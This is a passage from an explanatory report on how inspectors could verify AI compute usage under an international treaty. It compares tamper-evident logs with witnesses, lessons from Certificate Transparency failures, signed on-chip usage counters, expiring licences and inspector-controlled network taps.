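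Crosby and Wallach also let each hash in the tree carry a summary of the entries below it, such as the size of the largest job. If inspectors ask for every job on more than 1,000 accelerators, the provider sends the matching entries and, for each branch it leaves out, a summary showing that nothing in the branch is that large. The inspectors then know that the answer contains every matching entry in the log. But the provider has to include the summaries from the start, so the treaty would have to specify in advance which questions inspectors may ask.

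### Two versions of the same log

All these proofs are relative to a tree head, and the provider can sign conflicting tree heads for different readers, which is called a split view. Suppose account 4471, the drug company, asks for proof that the log contains its rental of 768 accelerators. The provider can show the company a log that lists 768 and show the inspectors another log of the same length that lists 512. Every proof in each log is valid, and the provider can keep adding to both for years as long as the company and the inspectors never compare tree heads.

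If they do compare tree heads, they will discover the fraud, because the provider will have signed two different roots for the same number of entries, which is evidence that anyone can check. Crosby and Wallach therefore require customers to pass each tree head to auditors as soon as they receive it, and assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

Newer systems use witnesses to check that a log stays consistent. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness remembers the last tree head it signed for each log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers ignore any tree head without enough witness signatures. A witness never examines the log's entries, so it needs no access to confidential data, but it also cannot vouch that the entries are true.

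The number of signatures required determines how many corrupt witnesses the log can tolerate. If readers require signatures from N of M witnesses, two conflicting tree heads need 2N signatures in total. At least 2N − M witnesses must therefore sign both, which an honest witness will not do. With seven witnesses and five signatures required, a government would have to control at least three witnesses to create a split view, or to stop the log by having them refuse to sign.

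Haber and Stornetta also proposed using a document's hash to choose, in effect at random, who must sign it. If a fraction ε of the possible signers are corrupt and k must sign, a forger needs ε⁻ᵏ attempts on average to draw only corrupt ones. With 90% corrupt and 500 signatures, that is nearly 10²³ attempts. But a treaty would not have thousands of witnesses. If half were corrupt and ten had to sign, the provider would need about 1,000 attempts, which it could make in an instant by changing a random number in one entry. For small groups, a fixed list of witnesses with a high threshold of required signatures is safer.

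### How the logs for website certificates failed

The best evidence on how such logs behave in practice comes from Certificate Transparency. When a browser connects to a website, it relies on a certificate that ties the site's name to a public key. Certificate authorities issue these certificates, and one issued wrongly lets an impostor pose as the site. The authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs, where site owners can look for any they did not request. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes a design in which anyone can audit both the logs and the authorities.

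In the original design, a log returns a signed receipt for each submission, promising to add the certificate within a stated time, called the maximum merge delay. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service, counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which were fatal to the log.

| What happened | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The log never added an entry it had promised | 6 | 6 |
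| The log added entries too late | 5 | 0 |
| The log was unavailable for several days | 5 | 3 |
| Tree heads contradicted one another | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry did not match the tree | 1 | 1 |
| Someone compromised the private key | 1 | 1 |

The system detected these failures, but most were mistakes rather than the malicious behavior it was built to catch. According to the timeline on Certificate Transparency's website, the Spanish operator Izenpe reused its real log's signing key for testing in 2016, inadvertently produced a split view, and was disqualified. Ayer attributes six of the 23 failures, and probably four more, to logs that accepted certificates first and merged them into the tree later, so some could be added late or never. He attributes two to cosmic rays.

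Ayer's post *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) describes an error in a log called Yeti 2022. On 30 June 2021, his monitor downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries and calculated a root that differed from the published one. He traced the problem to a single entry, flipped the bits of its hash one at a time, and found that the log had signed a tree in which one bit was wrong. The operator could not repair the error, because it had already published the tree head and nobody can construct an entry to fit a given hash, so it made the log read-only.

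A monitor's first alarm would have been the same if the operator had altered the entry on purpose. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, an announcement by Google's Chrome team, explains that Chrome treats nearly every log incident as equivalent to intentional misbehaviour. Chrome can do this because certificates carry receipts from several logs, and the receipts from the other logs still count when one log fails.

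Inspectors could not treat every flipped bit as a violation, because the treaty would soon collapse. They also could not accept every excuse, since a cheat would always have one ready. Cankaya (2026) raises this problem for AI agreements in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what its false alarms look like, and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice. A treaty could also borrow the redundancy of Certificate Transparency by having two separate machines build trees from the same entries, since a cosmic ray is very unlikely to cause the same error in both.

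After the log Sectigo Mammoth 2024 H1 failed, Palmer (2024) noted in *Announcing the retirement of Sectigo Mammoth 2024 H1 Log* that the log had issued receipts for at least two certificates it never added, and that as far as he understood there could be any number of others. Ayer recommends that a log issue no receipt until it has signed and stored a tree head covering the entry. A treaty should include the same rule, so that an entry counts as "committed" only once a tree head covers it. The rule needs careful wording, because Joyce (2018) found in *Maximum Merge Delay* that the original Certificate Transparency standard was inconsistent about what a log had to do before its deadline.

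### Witnesses, deadlines and outages under a treaty

The international body would be one witness. Others could include agencies of rival governments, institutes in neutral countries and competing cloud providers. A treaty between two blocs could require signatures from both, so that neither bloc alone could approve a split view, in which the provider shows different logs to different parties. Witnesses in the provider's own country would add little assurance if inspectors suspected its government. Inspectors and customers would also have to rely on the same witnesses, because separate sets of witnesses could each validly sign a different log.

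A witness's workload is light. IPng Networks, an independent operator, reports in *Certificate Transparency* that it tested a trial witness with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. But the witness infrastructure is still young. Transparency.dev describes 15 small dedicated devices with custodians around the world, all under one organisation's name, and wants more independent operators. In the first half of 2026, both IPng Networks and Google were still preparing their production witnesses.

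The provider can rewrite entries freely until it sends the next tree head. Schneier and Kelsey would set the reporting interval according to the expected rate of compromise. For a treaty, it should depend on how long a violation takes. The hidden run on 2,000 accelerators passes the limit of 10²⁴ operations after about two weeks. With monthly commitments, the provider could finish the run and then decide how to describe it. With hourly commitments, it would have to enter something for those accelerators about 350 times before the run reached the limit. The entries must also be hourly. If the metering system wrote one usage record at the end of each rental, a 90-day job would stay uncommitted for 90 days, however often the provider sent tree heads.

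Much shorter intervals are feasible. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* allows newer logs a maximum merge delay of one minute. DeBlasio (2024), in *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs*, notes that this puts fewer entries at risk if a log suddenly stops publishing. For a usage log the gain would be small, because each entry covers an hour. Some lateness is also inevitable. Hadfield (2016), in *Google Aviator incident under investigation*, reported that a backlog had raised the delay at one of Google's logs from about 1.5 hours to 26.2 hours in three days.

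During an outage the accelerators may keep running while no tree heads reach the inspectors. The provider still has to account for those hours later, but it can write the entries with hindsight. Chrome requires logs to be available 99% of the time (Ibarra Lopez, 2023, *Announcing new availability monitoring and requirements for logs trusted by Chrome*). The same standard would allow the example site 7.2 hours of downtime a month, or 144,000 chip-hours. Over 90 days that adds up to 432,000 chip-hours. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations needs about 694,000, so a provider that timed its outages well could do more than half of one during them.

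A treaty would therefore need a stricter rule than browsers do. Yandex's *Certificate Transparency policy* also forbids any single outage longer than the maximum merge delay. If the data line fails, the treaty could require the provider to read its tree heads to the inspectors by telephone, since a root written out is only 64 characters. If the metering system fails, it could require the provider to stop the affected accelerators after a few hours. The expense would give the provider a reason to keep the system working.

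### False, missing and lost entries

A commitment does not make an entry true, so it would not expose metering code that never records more than 512 accelerators per rental. Crosby and Wallach accept that a dishonest source can insert false entries, and promise only that nobody can later hide or change them undetected.

Inspectors also cannot tell from the log whether it contains every job, since a job started outside the scheduler may never produce an entry. In Certificate Transparency, browsers solve the corresponding problem by rejecting certificates without valid receipts. SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023) reports that browsers were rejecting more than 150,000 certificates issued in a single week. Browser rejection makes an unlogged certificate of little use to an impostor, but an accelerator will run a training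 job whether or not anyone recorded it.

Requiring an entry for every accelerator in every hour helps a little. The inspectors can count the entries, and if a month has fewer than 14.4 million, they know some are missing. To hide the run, the provider has to falsify entries instead of omitting them. This works only for accelerators on the inspectors' list.

Finally, inspectors cannot recover data from its hash. In June the provider may say that a storage failure destroyed the March entries for hall B. The inspectors would know exactly how many entries were gone, but not what they contained. The provider therefore has to keep the original entries, as it does in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), where network taps compute the hashes and the provider stores the original data for as long as the agreement requires. This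 is a modest burden for usage records, since the month's log takes 2.9 gigabytes at 200 bytes an entry. A provider could easily keep copies in several buildings, so a treaty could reasonably treat the loss of all of them as a violation in itself. It could excuse very small losses. An allowance of 0.1% would cover 14,400 chip-hours a month, equivalent to 20 accelerators running continuously.

### Why an early lie is harder to maintain

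Defenders of tamper-evident logs accept that a provider can enter false records, but they argue that it must decide on the false version early and then keep to it.

Suppose the provider records the 2,000 accelerators as idle throughout March. In May, a former employee gives the inspectors electricity readings showing that hall B drew full power all month. With an ordinary database, the provider could change the entries from "idle" to "weather model" and produce a contract to support the change. With a tamper-evident log, it has already committed to 1.44 million "idle" entries that it can't alter without detection. It can append corrections, as honest providers sometimes must, but these would all date from after the leak, and the inspectors could ask why nobody had noticed earlier that a tenth of the site was in use.

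A cleverer provider would have claimed to be running the weather model from the first day. That lie would last longer but take more work to maintain, because large training runs stop when hardware fails, restart from saved states and move to other machines. The provider has to keep each hour's entries consistent with these events as they happen, and with what the network engineers, the electricity company and the repair staff are recording at the same time. Cankaya similarly argues that states trying to cheat in secret are caught if they fail to stay hidden even once, so inspectors can add different checks until the risk outweighs the gain.

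Tamper-evident logs make other evidence more valuable, because the provider can't later change its records to fit a photograph or a power reading from March without detection. The case for the logs therefore depends on having such evidence. If nobody outside the provider's control ever measures anything in a data hall, entering false records at the start is no riskier for the provider than falsifying them later.

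### When the collusion begins

A provider acting alone can no longer hide the run by padding its honest customers' entries. Each customer can ask for all the entries under its account, with proof that the list is complete, and would find hours it never used. The witnesses prevent the provider from showing the inspectors a different list. The provider's safest course is still to report the accelerators as idle, as it was against the auditors, but it now has to commit to that claim hour by hour.

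If a provider colludes with its customer, the log's usefulness depends on when they agreed to do so. Crosby and Wallach designed their system so that an entry stays fixed even if the customer who sent it later joins the provider in trying to remove it. But if the two agreed on a false history before logging began, the log will preserve that history, and the inspectors will be in the same position as the auditor in the TokenProv tests, who accepted every consistent false history.

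Whether the log exposes interference by the host government depends just as much on when the interference begins. The government can seize the metering system and its current keys, but it cannot alter hashes that witnesses abroad already hold. The inspectors would notice within hours if it ordered the provider to stop sending tree heads, and at their next request for the March records if it had those destroyed. Either would prove obstruction, though not a training run. But if the government and provider planned the run together from the start, they could log false entries, and the hashes would match whichever entries the inspectors requested.

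## The case for chips that sign their own usage

A tamper-evident log preserves whatever the metering system writes, including an entry that lists a busy accelerator as idle. The accelerator performs every computation a treaty might restrict, whichever account or operator started the job. Supporters of on-chip verification therefore want the accelerator to count its own work and sign the total with a key the provider cannot read.

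Baker and colleagues rate this the most transparent of their six approaches, because the others infer a chip's activity from outside. It would expose two of the lies in the running example. If the metering code capped account 4471's recorded rental at 512 accelerators, the other 256 would still sign statements that they had worked. If an operator started a job on 2,000 accelerators outside the scheduler, there would be no usage record, but the counters on those chips would still advance.

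Some chips on sale can already sign statements about what they are and what software they run, a process engineers call attestation. The open problem is extending these statements to cover how much computation a chip has done.

### Secure boot

A chip's signature proves little if the provider can load software that signs anything. Secure boot is meant to prevent that. When the chip powers up, it runs a small program that the manufacturer fixed in read-only memory. This program checks the manufacturer's signature on the next program before starting it, that program checks the one after, and so on. The chip therefore runs only system software that the manufacturer approved, and this software can constrain everything the chip does afterwards.

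NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing is a good example. The company introduced it with the H100 generation to hide customers' code and data from the cloud provider. NVIDIA publishes only an overview, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues worked out much of the design by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026). A small security processor on the GPU starts first. The driver, the software through which the server controls the GPU, then sends the security processor the firmware for a second processor, which manages the rest of the chip. The security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on that firmware before running it.

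### Five certificates and a report

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique, unchangeable secret key into each GPU. At start-up, the GPU combines this device key with hashes of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. Different firmware would produce a different attestation key.

To check a report, a program must confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine GPU. It does so by following a chain of certificates, each a signed statement about who holds a key.

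| Certificate | Where the checking program gets it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | The device key vouches for the attestation key |
| Device identity | The GPU | This is a genuine NVIDIA GPU |
| Provisioner | The driver | The NVIDIA authority that signed the device's certificate |
| Model | The driver | The NVIDIA authority for this type of GPU |
| Root | The program's own copy | NVIDIA's highest authority, which signs for itself |

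The program keeps its own copy of the root certificate because a malicious driver could supply a false one. It verifies each signature, then uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

If the chain is valid, the program requests the attestation report. According to Gu and colleagues, the report has 64 measurement records and a block of data identifying the driver and firmware versions. Each record has the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a setting. The program downloads NVIDIA's list of correct hashes for those versions and compares them with the hashes in the report. If they all match, a genuine GPU is running known firmware in a known configuration.

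A GPU's attestation report identifies the chip and indicates to an inspector that it has not been tampered with, but does not measure how much work it has done. A GPU that had trained a model for a week could produce the same report measurements as one that had sat idle. No accelerator on sale seems to sign a running total of its use, although manufacturers publish too little about their firmware to rule this out.

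### What a signed usage statement would need

Suppose each accelerator had a counter of busy seconds that could only go up. At the end of hour n, the firmware would sign the chip's identity, the number of the hour, the counter reading Cₙ and a random number that the inspectors had just sent, which stops the provider from passing off an old statement as new. The use in that hour is the difference between two readings, Uₙ = Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁. When the inspectors add up N hours, the readings in between cancel out:

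U₁ + U₂ + … + U_N = C_N − C₀

A provider therefore gains little by withholding a statement. Suppose the statement for hour 500 never arrived. If the reading was 1,500,000 after hour 499 and 1,507,200 after hour 501, the chip was still busy for all of hours 500 and 501.

This works only if nobody can reset the counter. Ordinary memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the provider can overwrite a file on disk. Baker and colleagues discuss two ways to protect the count. The chip could keep it in one-way storage, for example by burning tiny fuses. That storage would need enough range that it never runs out, and a counter of hours has to reach 43,800 in five years. Alternatively, the chip could keep the count in powered memory and prove that the power had stayed on. The inspectors would send the chip a password at start-up and ask for it back later. A chip that had lost power would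 have lost the password too.

Inspectors would find it harder to detect hours when the chip ran without the counting firmware. If the provider restarted the chip with different software, the counter would stop, and the statements would look as if the chip had been switched off. One remedy is a second hardware counter that advances with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. Inspectors could also query chips at random moments and require a quick reply, but a site that disconnects its machines from outside networks for security may not be able to allow this.

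If chips record their usage in hours, a provider that runs them a fifth faster than their rated speed gets 1.2 hours' work out of each recorded hour. The firmware would therefore have to detect overclocking or count operations instead of hours.

If chips signed hourly statements of their usage, the provider could file each one with the matching entry in its log. The account name would still come from the metering system, because a chip has no record of which customer is paying for it. The signatures would therefore support the hours in a usage record but not the identity of the user.

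### Meters for bills that neither side trusts

Computer scientists first worked on this problem for cloud customers. In 2011, Vyas Sekar and Petros Maniatis called for "verifiable resource accounting", which would let customers check that they had consumed what they paid for and that an agreed policy justified that consumption.

*S-FaaS* (Alder, Asokan and colleagues, 2018) later applied the idea to services that run a customer's short program on request and charge by the fraction of a second. The meter runs inside an enclave, a protected area of an Intel processor that the provider's operating system cannot read or change. The processor had no clock that the enclave could trust, because the operating system can falsify the cycle count. S-FaaS therefore runs two threads (sequences of instructions) side by side on one processor core. One executes the customer's program, and the other repeats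 a loop of known length and counts the repetitions. If the operating system interrupts the customer's program, the processor cancels the repetition in progress and counting stops until the program resumes. When the program finishes, the enclave signs a record of the program's computing time, memory use and network traffic, and both the customer and the provider can check the signature.

On five standard benchmarks, metering raised the average running time by 5.3%, from 1.893 to 1.993 seconds. Encrypting the inputs and outputs and signing a receipt brought the overhead to 6.3%. The measuring code added about 731 lines to the enclave, few enough for an outsider to audit. These tests used an ordinary Core i5 processor and no accelerator.

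The design keeps a provider from overstating usage, but treaty inspectors need to catch a provider that understates it. The meter gives a lower bound, so it never reports more time than the program used. Alder and colleagues accept that a provider can interrupt the counting thread, because doing so only reduces the provider's own income. A provider hiding a training run could lower the count on purpose by pausing that thread while the customer's program kept running. Inspectors would need an upper bound, from a counter that keeps advancing unless the chip is demonstrably idle. Hardware is better suited to this than a program that shares its processor with the provider's operating system. The researchers included a secure tick counter among the features they wanted for Intel's enclaves.

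### Certificates that describe the job

Like billing data, even a perfect count would not show what the chips were used for.

Baker and colleagues' "workload certificates" would add this information. When the provider loads a job, it declares in a standard format whether the job is training a model or running a finished one, and where in memory the data and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) will be. The system software, which secure boot verifies, then compares the declaration with the code and data as the job runs. In a training job, for example, the chips should regularly pool their updates to the weights, and the main output should be the finished weights. The software signs either a certificate with its conclusions or a record of the data that inspectors can later test on a computer both sides trust.

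The software has to examine the work in progress. Checking only what enters and leaves the cluster would be easier, but a provider could evade that check by encoding a model's weights in files that look like weather data.

A provider might also delete an inconvenient certificate. To expose this, each chip would keep a protected count of the certificates it had issued, and each certificate would record the chip-hours it covers. The provider would then have to explain any of the site's chip-hours that no certificate covered. This use of compute accounting depends on knowing how many chips the site has and how long they ran. A provider could also mix ordinary chips into a cluster of reporting ones and pass unrecorded data or instructions through them. Baker and colleagues suggest that each reporting chip require proof that its neighbours run the same protocol.

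All this is only an outline. Programmers have released a limited workload certificate as open-source software, but nobody has built the comprehensive version. The problem of recognising weights or code that a provider has deliberately disguised also remains unsolved.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a working prototype that does part of what these chips would need to do. It uses an Intel server with an H100 GPU to produce signed evidence about operations on language models. For a training run, the server signs hashes of the dataset, the model's design, the training settings and the finished model, along with the GPU's attestation. Someone checking the evidence can confirm that a particular model came from particular data without seeing the model or the data.

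The main technical difficulty was that large datasets don't fit in protected memory. They stay on an ordinary disk, where the provider could change a record after the system has hashed it but before training uses it. The prototype therefore hashes each record as the training program reads it. Because training programs read records in random order, a hash chain would give a different result each time. The researchers instead multiply the individual hashes together, modulo a large prime number q:

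M = h(d₁‖1) × h(d₂‖2) × … × h(dₙ‖n) mod q

Here dᵢ is the record at position i and h is a hash function. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so M depends only on which records the program read. Including the position exposes a provider that supplies record 7 when the program asks for record 3.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a collection of novels. The measurements lengthened training from 401 to 425 minutes, or about 6%, when the dataset was on disk, but added only a few seconds when it was in protected memory. Preparing a dataset for training slowed much more, by around 40%, because the program does so little work on each record that hashing takes up a large share of the running time.

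The prototype's most important limitation for a treaty is that it produces evidence only on request. The provider could obtain flawless evidence for its declared jobs and request none for the hidden run. The experiment was also far smaller than a forbidden run. Training GPT-2 took about seven chip-hours, while a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations on the example site's accelerators takes about 694,000 chip-hours and uses many machines at once. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave distributed training to future work.

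### The cost of protected mode

Providers will ask how much speed they lose. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares runs with confidential computing on and off, using the same server, disks and eight B200 GPUs. Both authors work at the company Confidential.ai.

| Workload | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
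| Running a large model on four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Running a model on one GPU, software as shipped | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Encryption leaves the GPU's arithmetic about as fast as before but slows communication between the server's processor and the GPU, and between GPUs. Sending the GPU a command takes about 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5, which slows software that sends hundreds of small commands, though programmers can avoid most of that delay by bundling them. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange updates and have to encrypt every byte.

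If the whole example site were training models, a loss of 10–13% would be like switching off 2,000 to 2,600 accelerators. At $2 a chip-hour, that would cost $2.9 million to $3.7 million a month. The cost for a frontier training run is unknown, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers or the time that attestation takes.

A treaty might avoid most of this overhead. Workload certificates require secure boot, but Baker and colleagues treat confidential computing as optional, and a usage counter does not need encrypted traffic between chips. Signing itself takes little time. In the GPT-2 experiment, the processor and GPU took about one second to produce their signed evidence, which would be 0.03% of running time if a site did it every hour.

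Confidential computing could make metering harder in one respect. NVIDIA's tools for tracing a GPU's activity turn off in this mode so that protected data can't leak through them. A provider that switched the mode on across the site would lose some of the node-level readings that help distinguish training from other work, unless NVIDIA added a counter to the protected firmware.

### Older chips and the off switch

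Most installed accelerators probably could not take part in such a scheme. NVIDIA's GPUs from before the H100 have no confidential computing, and no current chip is known to have the usage counter. Other designers, including Google and Huawei, have built or announced confidential computing. NVIDIA supplies part of the H100's firmware with its drivers, so it might be able to add a signed count through an update. However, the count would survive a restart only if the chip had suitable storage. Replacing hardware is expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

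Software can fill a small part of the gap. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, note that many rented GPUs, especially consumer and workstation models, give the customer no access to attestation. Their program times how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different regions of memory. The pattern serves as a physical fingerprint and stayed almost constant on one GPU through six hours at full load. They also located a B200 to within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre by measuring how quickly it answered probes around the world.

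Inspectors could use the fingerprint to check that a chip they registered in January is still in its rack in June. But Alpay and Alpay achieved 100% accuracy in telling apart two GPUs of different models, and they rely on earlier research for the harder case of identical models. Inspectors would face that harder case at the example site, which has 20,000 accelerators that are supposed to be alike. The program also doesn't record what a chip did before or after the test.

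Newer chips raise a different problem, because their confidential computing mode can be turned off. On the H100, the setting is stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and whoever controls the server has tools to change it. The change takes effect at the next reset. A provider could attest in the morning, restart 2,000 GPUs in ordinary mode, train overnight and switch back by the next morning.

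A firmware update could perhaps remove the option to turn off secure boot. If the option has to stay, the treaty could treat a restart without approved firmware as tampering. Inspectors would learn of any work done after such a restart only when they next read the counter of unapproved clock cycles.

### Licences that expire

A stronger remedy is to make the chip's full operation depend on reporting. Under what Gabriel Kulp and colleagues called offline licensing in 2024, an accelerator works at full speed only while it holds a valid licence, a signed message that expires. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the chip periodically sends out its workload certificates and waits for a signed confirmation of receipt. If none arrives in time, the chip slows down or stops doing certain kinds of work, so a provider can't refuse to report for long without losing some use of it.

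The right length for a licence depends on the size of the site. The hidden run on 2,000 accelerators needs about two weeks to pass the treaty's limit, so weekly licences would stop it halfway. If the provider openly broke with the treaty and used all 20,000 accelerators, it would pass the limit in about 35 hours. A weekly licence would then allow 3.36 million chip-hours, nearly five times the 694,000 a forbidden run needs, while a daily licence would allow only 480,000. Licensing a number of chip-hours instead of a number of days would avoid setting a separate period for every site.

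If inspectors issue short licences, a broken connection or a diplomatic quarrel could halt a country's largest data centres within a day. Few governments would give a rival that power, which could be used for sabotage or blackmail as well as for enforcing an agreement. One safeguard is to require several parties to approve any refusal to issue a licence.

Baker and colleagues also suggest a milder arrangement in which the provider issues its own licences. Only a few of its chips, known to the inspectors, could approve requests. The inspectors would monitor all communication with these chips, so they would see every licence, but they could not block any. The provider would need spare approving chips in secure places, because an enemy who destroyed the originals could otherwise shut down everything that depended on them.

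### Cheating with honest chips

A provider's safest option against auditors and logs was to report the 2,000 accelerators as idle. If the chips worked as designed, a provider acting alone would lose that option, because the chips' counters would show that they had been used. It could still record the hours as a weather model for an affiliated company, and a usage counter alone would not contradict that. Workload certificates might, if the system software could recognise disguised training code. The provider could also use undeclared chips, or older ones that have no counter.

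Collusion between a cloud provider and its customer undermines signed chip records much less than it undermines an audit, because the two companies can agree on a false invoice but cannot change the chip's count. The customer can still help disguise the work, since it writes the code and can make a training run resemble whatever permitted job the two have declared. How well the method works against both companies therefore depends on the unsolved problem of recognising disguised code and weights.

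A host government cannot alter signed statements once they are abroad. If it ordered the provider to stop sending them, the inspectors would soon notice, as they would with a log, and chips that needed licences from abroad would then slow down. A government planning a violation from the start would do better to build the cluster from chips that never had to report, or to have a domestic chipmaker sign firmware that undercounts usage.

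## The case for instruments the inspectors control

Audited accounts, tamper-evident logs and signed chip counters all rely on evidence that the provider or its chip supplier produced. Some researchers want inspectors to gather their own evidence at the data centre and check the usage record against it, rather than try to authenticate the companies' evidence.

Suppose the record lists 2,000 accelerators as running a weather model for an affiliated company. To check the entry without relying on who signed it, the inspectors would ask for the data that went into and out of those machines and compare it with fingerprints that their own equipment took at the time. Then they would rerun part of the job to see whether a weather model gives the same results.

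Cankaya has worked this out in detail, under the principle "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". A treaty might let companies run only approved models, or ban certain uses of them, and he considers totals of operations too coarse to check either rule. He therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass (a single run of data through a model). Baker and colleagues give a different reason for using separate devices. If one chip both does the work and reports on it, its designers have to trade speed against security, which a separate monitoring device lets them avoid.

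Separate devices also suit accelerators that providers have already installed. Cankaya wants to build his system from parts with existing supply chains, so a site could be ready in weeks or months. He expects governments and companies to accept it only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

### What a network tap records

A network tap copies or hashes the data passing through a cable. Telephone companies use taps for lawful wiretaps, and Deutsche Börse used 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt to capture and time-stamp traffic on its exchange network.

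Inspectors could tap two main kinds of traffic in a data centre. One runs between the servers and the outside world, and includes customers' questions, the answers, files and administrators' commands. The other runs between accelerators working on the same job. It is far heavier and consists mostly of intermediate numbers that mean little on their own. Cankaya would tap the first kind by default.

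A full copy of the traffic would give foreign inspectors the provider's secrets and its customers' data, so his taps send out only hashes. He also wants the taps to be too simple to hack. Their circuits would be fixed, with no software to alter, and would process only the outer structure of each packet (the small unit in which networks carry data), so they would treat a chatbot's answer and a file download alike. Any program that has to interpret the contents runs later, in a separate room.

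### One question and its answer

Suppose a chemist at the drug company, account 4471, sends a question to a language model at the site, and the model replies with 120 tokens.

The tap hashes everything on the cable, including the question on its way in and the answer on its way out. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each packet carries one token and the tap computes one hash for every 150 packets. If the next user's answer has 70 tokens, the first hash covers the chemist's whole answer and the first 30 tokens of the next user's. The second hash starts with the remaining 40. These hashes give the inspectors evidence, from a device they trust, of exactly which data passed that point.

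The tap sends the hashes towards the inspectors through an optical fibre. On the way, a passive splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together, divides the light between the inspectors and the provider. The provider recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap is sending correct hashes and no secrets. The tap leaves out time stamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message, so each side records when the hashes arrive.

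A hostile tap might still hide a message in the light itself or in the timing of its signals. To prevent this, the hashes pass through the provider's relay, which converts the light into an electrical signal and sends out new light on its own schedule. Because the relay could alter the hashes, another splitter sends a copy of the relay's output back to the inspectors' tap, which can compare that copy with the hashes it sent.

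Meanwhile the provider stores the plaintext (the original, readable data) and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which items. For example, an entry might label the hashes between two given times as belonging to the answer to the chemist's question. The inspectors don't have to trust the manifest, because they will discover a false label if they later have the data examined. They use it to choose what to examine, since without it they would have to request long stretches of traffic and hope that these contained complete files.

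Months later, the inspectors pick a random sample of hashes that happens to include the chemist's. They send their request into an isolated audit room inside the data centre, over a link with only a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other. The provider can monitor the link to check that nothing travels back along it. The provider then has to supply the plaintext, the manifest entries and the settings of the job.

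The audit room contains at least three small computer clusters, including one trusted by the provider's side, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each cluster receives the same data, reassembles the packets and checks them against the hashes and the manifest. It then runs the model on the chemist's question to see whether the recorded answer comes out. Finally, it checks whether the job follows the treaty's rules, for example whether the model is approved.

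Re-running a large model takes fast accelerators, which are too complex for anyone to secure fully. Cankaya proposes using a small, trusted computer to send the accelerators the original input while withholding the recorded output. A compromised accelerator then has to do the computation, because it can't simply return the recorded output.

Finally, the clusters compare their results, and nothing leaves the room unless they match. The result goes out through the same splitters and relay, so both sides receive identical copies. If nothing is wrong, it may contain only a list of the hashes checked. The inspectors learn that this part of the provider's account was accurate, and the drug company's question never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

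### When a check fails

Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the provider cannot produce the plaintext, or produces one with the wrong hash, the provider has failed outright. If the model's answer differs from the recorded one, the provider may have declared false settings or a different job, but the equipment may also have malfunctioned. If the clusters' results differ, the clusters release nothing and an investigation begins.

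The provider can therefore use its cluster to block an unwelcome verdict, but not without being noticed. The inspectors could abuse the same rule by having their cluster disagree on purpose, which would send them a single yes-or-no signal about the secret data it examines. Both sides would therefore have to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate. Cankaya leaves open what an investigation would involve, because the answer is partly political.

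Because the provider keeps the plaintext, the inspectors can re-examine old traffic with better software. A cheater would have to anticipate what programs written years later might detect. In the forum version of his paper, Cankaya adds that audits can't wait indefinitely, because penalties have to come soon enough to deter cheating.

Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for the audit room. A system called CIVET analyses sensor readings from a warhead and gives inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. But CIVET performs one narrow task on simple hardware. The audit room has to run large models and whatever screening programs the parties choose, which gives an attacker many more possible weaknesses to exploit.

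### The Secure Gateway Device

In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published a more detailed design for a tap at the edge of a site, which they call the Secure Gateway Device. It would normally sit just behind the point where the data centre decrypts traffic from outside, and in front of the internal network that leads to the servers. Every accelerator's connection to the outside would have to pass through such a device. A large site would probably need many, perhaps one for each pod (a group of closely linked servers).

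The device hashes each packet's payload, meaning the question, answer or file inside, and leaves out the header, which works like an address label. Some header fields can hold almost any number, so a sender could use them for hidden messages. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers, but whoever chose the numbers could use them for messages as well. The two sides therefore choose them together. Each commits to a number, then both reveal theirs, and the device combines the two by writing 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ:

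0110 combined with 1010 gives 1100.

Neither side can steer the result, because each made its choice before it knew the other's. Both sides then use splitters to check that the device used the agreed numbers. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between packets can't carry a message.

The only parts both sides have to trust are passive optical ones, which Cankaya thinks they could examine under a microscope. The provider checks the hashes that the inspectors' processor computes, and the inspectors check the provider's relay, which forwards the hashes. The two sides therefore don't need a processor they both trust, which would be very hard to build for rival states.

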